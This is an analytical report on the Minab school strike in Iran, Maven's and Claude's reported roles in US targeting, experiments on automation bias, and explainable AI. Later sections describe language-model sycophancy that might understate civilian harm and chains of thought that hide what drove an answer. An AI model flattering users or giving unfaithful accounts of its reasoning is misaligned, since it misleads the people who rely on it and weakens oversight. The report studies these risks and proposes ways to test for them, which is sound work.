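In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, the reviewers were confident that the site was military. Both accounts can be true. An alert that a record is old does not show that a building is a school, and the commanders who dismissed the alerts may not have told the reviewers about them. But the accounts imply different remedies. If nobody later in the process knew that the record was out of date, the force needs to pass warnings on with the target file. Better software would have helped people who approved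 the target despite knowing this only if it had prevented them from proceeding.

### What Maven did and what staff expected of it

US forces prepared the opening attack with the Maven Smart System. According to The Free Press Journal's summary, Bloomberg reported that the Minab site was already classified as an IRGC site when staff processed it through Maven with other locations, and that it then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. EconoTimes reports that Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

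"Recommended" does not specify what the software contributed. Maven may have ranked the site above others or only kept it on a list that planners had supplied, and it may also have proposed a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, but they were describing the campaign as a whole, not the Minab strike specifically.

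The size of the opening attack has also led to confusion. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, which includes the language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The similarity between these numbers does not show that AI found every target struck, or that Claude processed the record for the school.

No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned. According to the available reports, a site that humans had misclassified went through AI-assisted planning, and people approved it. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment.

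Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some people at CENTCOM appeared to trust Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that the government's data, and the job of finding flaws in the intelligence, were not its responsibility. It added that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

People familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but said users can come to expect more of a system than the contract promises. An officer using Maven, for example, might assume that it compares the many sources it can access. Even if the contract defined Palantir's duties correctly, a check could go undone because each side believed it was the other's job.

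The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the way staff configured the system could also matter. Such platforms let planners select datasets, and can flag old data or prompt planners to add recent imagery. On this view, using old data was a preventable configuration failure. CNN reported that alerts existed, which supports part of this argument, but it isn't clear whether they appeared in Maven or only in another program that supplied it with data.

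After the strike, Palantir reportedly added tools to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". A source told Bloomberg that the tools also flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times. Staff at CENTCOM had reportedly expected this kind of check before the attack. The addition suggests that Palantir or its customer saw a need for such checks, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

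If the tools still cannot search the system that contains the 2019 note, they will not find it. They might instead catch the Minab error by comparing the label "IRGC facility" with newer satellite images, but they would have to recognise a small school next to a base. A useful test would run the tools on old target records, some with known errors, and measure how many errors they find and how many valid records they wrongly flag. No results from such a test are public.

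### Bad data

The wrong database entry could have led to the strike without any AI, because a planner working by hand from the same database would also have read "IRGC facility". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the compound had probably been on a US target list compiled over decades. They said AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas this was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance.

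Semafor's sources were describing normal procedure and, like everyone else outside the inquiry, may not have seen the file. They also said human reviewers would have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If that review took place, the reviewers missed the school, and why they missed it matters for judging AI's role. Misreading a recent image would be an ordinary human error, but skipping the image because they thought Maven had compared it with the record would be an error that depended on the software.

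Even a strike planned from the database alone might have involved some AI. According to Straight Arrow News, the old intelligence came partly from the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, an AI-powered platform due to replace an older one. But the site was classified as military years before this war, and no public account attributes that classification to an algorithm.

The strike almost certainly would not have happened without bad data. Military experts told Semafor that the school would have come off the target list if the database had identified it as a school. But the entry had been wrong for about ten years without causing an attack, so the error cannot explain why the strike happened that morning or why nobody had corrected the entry beforehand.

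### Misplaced reliance

If staff left out a check because they expected Maven to do it, the strike might not have happened without AI, because a team that knew it had no automatic check might have assigned someone to look for old records. This is the most direct way the software could have contributed to the strike without making an error itself.

Little published evidence links the strike to overreliance on Maven. Bloomberg's sources say that "some" CENTCOM personnel relied too much on the system, but they do not connect that reliance to a specific step in the Minab file. In *Провал розвідки і технологій*, the Ukrainian outlet Focus.ua reports that one official who took part in the inquiry said they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab showed they should never be too confident. He was talking about the intelligence, and officers can trust a wrong entry on paper as much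 as one in Maven.

According to CNN's sources, commanders disregarded computer alerts that correctly warned of old data, which would be the opposite of automation bias. The same headquarters could have made both mistakes, by accepting the list that one program helped produce and ignoring another program's warnings about the records behind it.

Investigators examined targeting records, messages and computer logs, and interviewed service members involved in the strike. They could use this material to test whether misplaced reliance on Maven explains the strike. They could find out whether the reviewer who cleared the Minab site opened an image, its date and how long it stayed on the screen. They could then ask what the reviewer believed Maven had already checked. If the reviewer knew that Maven did not compare old labels with new images, misplaced reliance would be a poor explanation for this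 strike, however common it was elsewhere at CENTCOM.

### Political time pressure

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Negotiations with Iran had just collapsed, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time to finalise targets. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school, after staff cuts described in a later section.

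Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify for targets planned in advance. Troops under fire may have to decide at once. The United States chose when to begin this war, and the school building was in a fixed location. Delay could still have been a military disadvantage, since IRGC personnel might have left the base after the first attacks elsewhere. But that risk is a reason to strike an active base early, and planners could rely on it only if they had checked which buildings the base still used.

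Without AI, the order would still have put staff under pressure. Whether it would have led to the same strike depends on how they would have handled the deadline. Suppose, for example, that 50 people have three 12-hour days, or 1,800 staff-hours. If each target takes three hours by hand, they can prepare 600 targets. If software reduces this to ten minutes, 1,000 targets take about 167 staff-hours.

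With these invented figures, a list made by hand would have left out 400 of the 1,000 targets. If all the targets had equal priority, the school would have had a 40% chance of escaping attack on the first day. The chance would have been smaller if planners valued the site highly because it was near the Strait of Hormuz. Staff without software might also have met the deadline by copying the old target list and checking almost nothing, with the same result.

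The invented staff could instead have used the time the software saved to check its targets. After preparing 1,000 targets in 167 hours, it would have 1,633 hours left, or about 98 minutes for each target, enough to find a recent photograph of most fixed sites and check what each building was. The real headquarters had the same choice between more checking and more targets, though its staff numbers and working times are not public. CNN's report that analysts did not update every record before the attack suggests that the headquarters put more targets ahead of more checking.

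Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the debate should go beyond whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, because such systems can amplify existing failures. The Minab evidence fits that argument but does not prove it. The error came from the old entry, and officials in several accounts describe a deadline that discouraged anyone from correcting it. AI may have made an attack of that size possible within the deadline. Showing that it did would require the Pentagon to disclose how many targets its staff could have prepared without Maven and where the school ranked among them.

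### Questions that could have exposed the error

An engineer could have asked whether Maven compares a site's classification with newer evidence, and which databases it cannot search. If Palantir's description of its role is accurate, staff could not count on Maven to find faults in the intelligence. The answers would have corrected the reported belief that the software was checking for old intelligence, and might have led someone to search the system that contained the analyst's note, though they would not have revealed the school by themselves.

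The legal adviser could have asked more directly what the building was currently used for and when the image showing it was taken. Anyone who answered with a clear image from 2018 or later should have seen the football pitch and the play markings. An answer that relied only on the database entry would have shown that nobody had checked the site recently. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a legal argument that a later section examines.

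The question had to be about the building that the missiles would hit, because other reasonable questions could have produced reassuring answers. Asking whether the sources agreed would not have exposed the error if every source repeated the same entry. Asking whether the site was on the no-strike list of protected places might not have exposed it either. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that cuts had stopped the office's work on updating it. Asking whether the site was an IRGC compound could have produced an accurate "yes", since most accounts place a working base beside the school.

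The useful question for the commander was which targets had a warning about old data, and what would be lost by leaving them until someone had checked. An honest answer would have separated fixed buildings from mobile missile launchers and given analysts time to answer the legal adviser's question about the school. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew about the warnings and decided not to wait.

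## Experiments on how officers respond to machine advice

The Minab accounts suggest that one headquarters may have both trusted software too much and ignored its correct warnings, but an inquiry into one strike can't show how common either mistake is. In an experiment, researchers decide beforehand when the machine will be wrong, show many people the same cases and count how many notice the errors.

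### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all future army officers, with 702 members of the public. The cadets, who took part in May 2025, volunteered from a compulsory course for a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

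Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using a guide to its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to look. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

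The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, by counting how often someone switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. Cadets did so in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. But both percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

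The cadets' result is better than it first appears, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and more of the cadets' first answers were probably right. In practice rounds, cadets had been right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues define it as rejecting correct advice and report almost the same rate for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds, but only about half of those 516 rounds can have contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer,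 but 516 is about the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If rounds with agreement were counted, the cadets would have had more of them, and they could have rejected correct advice less often than the public did despite the similar percentages.

On the published measures, the cadets showed less automation bias than the public but no less algorithm aversion. This does not establish that military training made the difference, because people were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets were more likely to be men and to have a technical education, and they all came from one country's academy. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that education and exposure to AI helped. In their statistical model, though, a participant's AI background did not predict automation bias, and neither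 did age, sex, attitudes to AI or practice scores, so the model does not identify what made the cadets less biased.

### The earlier survey in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provided the public sample of 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The study used the same aircraft task and tested whether reliance on AI changes with a person's knowledge of it, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience.

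They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. The results roughly followed that pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The last figure is based on few people, since most participants scored low on the index and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

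The curve shows who was most easily moved by the AI, but a person who switches after correct advice has used it well. Identifying automation bias would therefore require counting switches after correct and incorrect advice separately. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds and less if they had done well in practice, which is sensible for people who know how good they are at a task.

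### Israeli personnel and Australian trainees

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, examines a task closer to approving a strike than identifying an aircraft is. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high.

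Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias and objects that legal scholars often assume such bias without testing for it. He describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

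The objection is fair, but comparing two sources can't rule out that officers rely too much on both. Suppose officers approve 90% of mistaken strikes when analysts propose them and 80% when software proposes the same strikes. They favor the analysts but still approve most of the software's mistakes. To test for this, a researcher has to include strikes that participants should reject and give participants enough evidence to see why.

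*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 experiment in which every case had a right answer. 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but the rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and the labels were wrong in half of the labelled versions.

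The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on what they saw themselves, perhaps because the instructions had warned them that labels could be inaccurate. With 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In one set of clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with anything from some harm to a large benefit.

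In the clips where the stranger held either a rifle or a camera, the trainees made far more errors when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that with clear video the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time for the rifle and about 29% for the camera. The correct decision was not to shoot the person with the camera, so most of the errors were shots at someone who posed no threat. A correct label could have prevented some of those shots, but only if the trainees had believed it.

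### Four results that are easy to confuse

An army could judge how well its staff use software by whether they trust it, how often they agree with it, how often the final decision is right, or how often they catch its mistakes. One of these measures can rise while another falls, and the studies use different ones.

| Study | Participants | Main result measured |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Switching after advice |
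| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | Switching, and following wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approval of strikes proposed by people or software |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Lushenko | Senior officers at two US war colleges | Stated trust |

A hypothetical example shows how agreement can mislead. A headquarters uses software that makes 100 recommendations to attack, 80 sound and 20 mistaken. The staff then get a new display that presents the same recommendations more persuasively.

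| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted, of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Mistaken recommendations accepted, of 20 | 5 | 16 |
| Agreement with the software | 77% | 94% |
| Correct decisions | 87% | 82% |
| Software errors caught | 75% | 20% |

The staff's accuracy has fallen from 87% to 82%, close to the 80% the software achieves on its own. The change is worse for civilians than that drop suggests, because mistaken attacks have more than tripled. A survey would probably still find that staff trusted the software more, and a manager could report that they now agreed with it 94% of the time.

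Stated trust is the weakest guide to behaviour. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general index of trust in AI, but they switched their answers less often and were less inclined to think AI more accurate than people.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied stated trust among officers much more senior than the cadets. In October 2023 he gave students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges nine descriptions of a military AI technology in a large war, each with a different mix of features, and asked how much they trusted it. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects trust. The features included the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated it.

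Precision had one of the clearest effects on trust. On a scale from zero to one, officers' average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise, a difference of a little less than half a step on the five-point scale they used. Officers also trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when it was subject to international rules. Lushenko presents these as findings about strategic decisions, the kind that political leaders and top commanders make about a war. But the officers rated a technology that US Army forces had adopted, and did not have to decide whether to follow strategic advice from it.

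Distrust does not necessarily stop an officer from using a system. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. Orders, lack of time or the lack of an alternative could explain that.

### Proportionality has no answer key

Each aircraft in the experiment was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. They could not do the same for a judgement that civilian harm would be excessive. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by Daniel Statman and colleagues, found wide disagreement among experts asked to make proportionality decisions. A reader unaware of this disagreement might blame software for inconsistency that existed before it was introduced.

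The baseline also changes what an experiment with AI advice would need to measure. Suppose ten legal advisers read a file without a recommendation, and the number of civilian deaths they would accept ranges from two to 20. Ten others read the same file with a software suggestion of ten, and their answers fall between eight and 12. The second group agree more with one another, and a commander would find their advice easier to use, but they may have moved towards a number chosen by a programmer. A third group should therefore see the same file with a suggestion of four. If their answers gather around four, the software is setting the standard, and the agreement among advisers does not show whether that standard is right.

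*Black Box Warfare* is relevant to this question because collateral damage affected how participants responded to the software. However, its reported outcome is willingness to approve a strike, which does not isolate judgements about proportionality. Someone may refuse because the harm seems excessive or because they doubt that the software has found the right target. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) raises a similar concern to Dorsey's about reliance on numbers, but its argument is legal and historical. An experiment like the one with three groups could test part of that argument.

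### What might help

The West Point results seem to support training as a remedy, but they compare two populations, not the same people with and without a course. In the nine-country survey, people with a little AI background switched more than people with almost none, so a short course might make officers more willing to follow a system without making them better at finding its faults. For a convincing test, researchers would assign officers to training at random and, some months later, plant mistakes in their practice files.

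Another common proposal is to make officers decide before they see the advice. In both aircraft experiments, all participants did this and were reminded of their first answer before giving their final one, which may have kept switching low. No group saw the advice first, so we can't tell from the results how much the order mattered, or how many people kept a wrong answer because they had already committed to it.

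The evidence on showing uncertainty is more direct. Cadets switched after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested and 4.6% of those from one described as still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI. The public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The same paper gives higher switching rates in its summary tables, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged confidence. It was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Paying attention to a label helps only if the label is true. The same cadets might have relied heavily on the 95% score in the invented town, where about 15% of flags were right.

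The Australian trainees received a general warning that software makes mistakes, and they may have responded by ignoring correct labels along with wrong ones. Telling trainees when the labels tend to fail, for instance at long range or in poor light, seems more useful. Researchers could then measure whether the trainees became more sceptical only in clips with those conditions.

In the Israeli experiments, participants preferred human sources unless they were given more detailed information, which, according to the abstract, also led them to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully. Whether that is an improvement depends on which strikes they became more willing to approve. In the experiment set in an invented headquarters, a more persuasive display also reduced aversion to the machine's advice.

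Some headquarters may prefer to assign a dissenter, someone whose job is to argue against the recommendation. Participants in the West Point and Australian experiments worked alone, so the results don't show whether this would help. One reason to try it is a 2025 review of human–AI collaboration by Romeo and Conti. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the review, the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently, while simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A dissenter who has only the same file can engage critically with the recommendation, but needs access to other evidence to verify it independently.

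Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from outside targeting. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier experiments often concentrated on aviation and pilots. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, published in a medical informatics journal and quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This probably matters for targeting, because people have less reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right. One of Lavender's users gave a similar reason why checks on it became shorter. Remedies from these other fields may transfer less easily, because a pilot can often compare an instrument with others and a doctor may see how the patient does, while a targeting analyst may never learn who was in the building.

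### From a survey to a headquarters

Real operations have produced both algorithm aversion (wrongly rejecting machine advice) and automation bias (relying on it too much), and neither is a fixed trait of soldiers. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence batteries killed three people. An automated aid had made an error, and the units were used to leaving the automated settings on.

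The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting rates. Officers elsewhere would plausibly also pay more attention to a well-tested adviser, but the results do not establish that a headquarters would follow 8% of its software's errors. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, with little time per image but no danger, exhaustion or superior asking for more targets. The advice was also right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance, so ignoring it was reasonable. With a system that is right 90% of the time, ignoring the advice could lead to more mistakes, and months of good results could make officers less likely to check it.

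Kahn and colleagues also excluded the harder rounds from the measure of automation bias, because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice. Those rounds were the most like targeting. The reviewers of the Minab file may have been in a similar position if they had only the same old database entry. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine gave no warning. Wood and colleagues urge caution in criticising military AI systems, and the same caution applies to reassuring results.

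Kahn and colleagues add that harm can occur without individual bias. If standing procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, even an officer with excellent judgement may follow its advice. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such a test could vary the orders as well as the software, for example by telling one team to clear 100 files in an hour and another to take as long as it needs.

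An experiment that examines one recommendation at a time also cannot show the effect of a large increase in the number of recommendations. Shereshevsky considers that increase a deeper risk than automation bias, though he bases this view on theory, not on his data. In his example, an AI system generates 50 lawful targets a day. An officer who rejected half of them would look strongly averse to algorithms in any of these studies, but would still approve more than 9,000 attacks a year.

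## Explanations, language models and AI agents in military staffs

In the Israeli experiments, participants considered the software's recommendations more carefully when they received more detailed information. Which details help depends on the reader. An engineer who doubts the flag on the invented block needs to find the fault, such as the input that caused the software to list the building. The legal adviser needs facts that bear on a legal condition, above all what the block contributes to the enemy today. The commander needs reasons to write in the decision record. An investigator needs to reconstruct, months later, what the system received, produced and displayed.

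One explanation rarely serves everyone who needs one. A printout of the model's internal calculations might help an engineer but would be useless to a commander, and a clear one-sentence reason may leave out the step an investigator has to find.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. The most accurate machine-learning methods seemed to be the hardest to explain, and DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as making models more explainable while keeping them highly accurate. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate and often raises false alarms. The analyst should be able to learn why the software made a recommendation, where it tends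 to fail and how it will behave next time.

Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams trained neural networks to use features that people can recognise. Others chose more transparent kinds of model, or tested a finished model as a black box and built a simpler model to approximate it.

The explanations shown to users took several forms. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. An explanation by example shows similar cases from the training data, so that an analyst can see what the software treats as a command post. A counterfactual describes a change that would have produced a different answer. Charles River Analytics, one of the contractors, looked for such changes inside a pedestrian detector. It examined how the model represented concepts that people recognise, then tested how including or removing them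 affected the output. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes typical examples as more useful for inspecting a model and counterfactuals as friendlier to its users. For the invented block, a counterfactual might read "without the database entry, the software would not have flagged this building", which both the engineer and the lawyer could act on.

The programme's teams compared users who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, along with a control group that used an ordinary unexplained system. They measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed the task better and knew when to trust the system.

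Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation, reports studies with about 12,700 participants, of whom researchers supervised only 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. The presentation gives no effect sizes, so these findings are of little use for estimating how many mistakes explanations would prevent in a headquarters.

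In one of the medical studies, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. A targeting officer could similarly learn which buildings the software will flag without learning which ones are command posts.

Studies outside the programme have found limited or mixed benefits from heat maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that the maps helped people notice some features an image classifier responded to, but helped them only slightly in predicting its output on new images. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and concluded that they had "severely dampened" the early optimism. In some of the studies the maps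 helped only when the AI was right, and in others only when it was wrong. An army that wants to use heat maps to catch errors would therefore have to test them on its own task.

### A convincing heat map and a stale source

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader and faithful if it correctly describes what determined the output. It can be one without the other, because readers judge plausibility by comparing the explanation with what they already believe, whereas testing faithfulness means changing an input and seeing whether the output changes.

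Suppose the software in the invented town adds up points and flags any building that reaches 60. The satellite image of the block is worth 35 points, including 10 for the aerials on the roof, more than for any other feature. The 14-month-old database entry adds another 40, for a total of 75. The screen shows a heat map of the image with the aerials in red. An officer who expects a command post to have aerials will find the map convincing.

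If the engineer covers the aerials, the total falls to 65 and the software still flags the block. Deleting the database entry instead lowers the total to 35 and removes the flag. The heat map describes the image correctly, but the database entry isn't part of the image, so the map would look the same if the entry were a day old.

A better display would divide all 75 points among all the inputs, which would direct the staff to the database. They still could not tell from the display that the entry was out of date unless it also showed the entry's date. At Minab, a completely faithful explanation could have read "listed as an IRGC facility", which would have matched the database even though the site was a school.

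Readers may also miss an error that an explanation reveals if they share the assumption behind it. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl disputes the idea that better technology, including DARPA's explainable systems, can make military decisions neutral. She describes software that looks for threats in how people walk and may misidentify a civilian with a disability. A heat map over the civilian's legs would accurately show what the software relied on, but an officer who shares the assumption built into the software about what a threat looks like would take the map as confirmation. Asking for a comparison might work better, such as why the label is "command post" and not "radio repair shop". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds that researchers have not adequately evaluated such contrastive explanations.

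### Language models as staff officers

A language model generates text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a vast body of writing. Staff can ask it questions in plain language or have it condense reports and draft plans. In March 2025, Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril won a contract to build Thunderforge, a planning tool for US commands in Europe and the Pacific. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites official descriptions of Thunderforge as software that drafts operations plans and orders and war-games the options.

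More is publicly known about Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, but there are conflicting accounts of its role in Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) says that Maven uses Claude to analyse the data it collects. The Zambian Observer's *Targeting at “Machine Speed”* makes the stronger claim that Claude suggested precise coordinates and ranked targets in the war with Iran. That article is a second-hand summary of a Washington Post report based on three unnamed people.

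These accounts are compatible if Claude ranked places that people then had to nominate as targets. But a point of interest with coordinates and a high rank is already close to a proposed target, and none of the accounts identifies who nominated the targets or what evidence they used.

In late February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic, after a dispute over whether the company's policies could restrict autonomous weapons and surveillance. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites two people who said that Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude. One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's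 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*), though this is the supplier's own assessment. A different model can produce different summaries from the same instructions, so tests done with Claude would not carry over to its replacement.

### What a fluent summary can leave out

The file on the invented block might contain the old database entry, the drone crew's report of couriers and the analyst's note that the couriers may be customers of a money-transfer office. A language model could condense these into one sentence: "Multiple sources indicate that the block is an active command post with regular courier traffic."

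The sentence reads well, and a busy commander would welcome it, but it omits the age of the entry, the analyst's dissent and the uncertainty about who the couriers are. The word "active" makes the sentence smoother, but no document described the command post that way. Staff officers write such sentences too, but the commander can ask them what they left out and why.

Links to sources help with some of these problems. A more careful summary would state that a 14-month-old database entry lists the block as a headquarters, that a drone crew saw couriers this week and that one analyst offers an innocent explanation. Each statement would link to the passage it came from. A reader who tried to check the word "active" would then find no passage that supports it.

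Readers can't use links to find documents that the summary leaves out. If the model read 40 reports and cited three, the screen should also list the other 37, with any that contradict the conclusion shown first. Checking 12 links at 30 seconds each would take all six minutes that each file received in the invented headquarters, so the reader would have to start with the few statements on which the attack depends.

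In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They suggest that a system might understate expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have observed sycophancy in experiments, but the memo cites no military case. A headquarters could test for it by submitting the same file twice, once with "confirm that this strike is acceptable" and once with "find reasons against this strike", and checking whether the factual statements change.

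### Whether a model's stated reasoning can be relied on

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like the record an investigator needs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve it, and to consider buying only systems whose chains of thought are faithful and readable.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason acknowledged less than 20% of the time that they had relied on the hint. Other researchers shorten the reasoning or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the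 altered steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model may keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

Some findings are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. Research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also found that a model's written steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer. The steps might therefore be more trustworthy when the model is solving a hard problem, such as reconciling twenty reports, than when it is assessing a building that the database already labels as military.

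The 20% figure comes from tests of 2025 models with planted hints, so it is not the error rate of a military system in 2026. But it is too low to treat written reasoning as a log of what happened inside the model.

A headquarters can test for itself whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change the factor that the model called decisive and check whether the answer changes as its reasoning implied. For the invented block, the engineer could also change a factor that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose the model reads the file 20 times with the old database entry and recommends an attack 18 times, but its reasoning mentions the entry in only three of those 18. Without the entry, it recommends an attack four times in 20. The entry drives most of the recommendations, but most of the written explanations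 omit it. An investigator would therefore need the documents that the model retrieved and its instructions, version and outputs, as well as its reasoning.

### A benchmark of legal risk

Drinkall tested whether language models would choose unlawful targets in a simulated war. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, divided equally among military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

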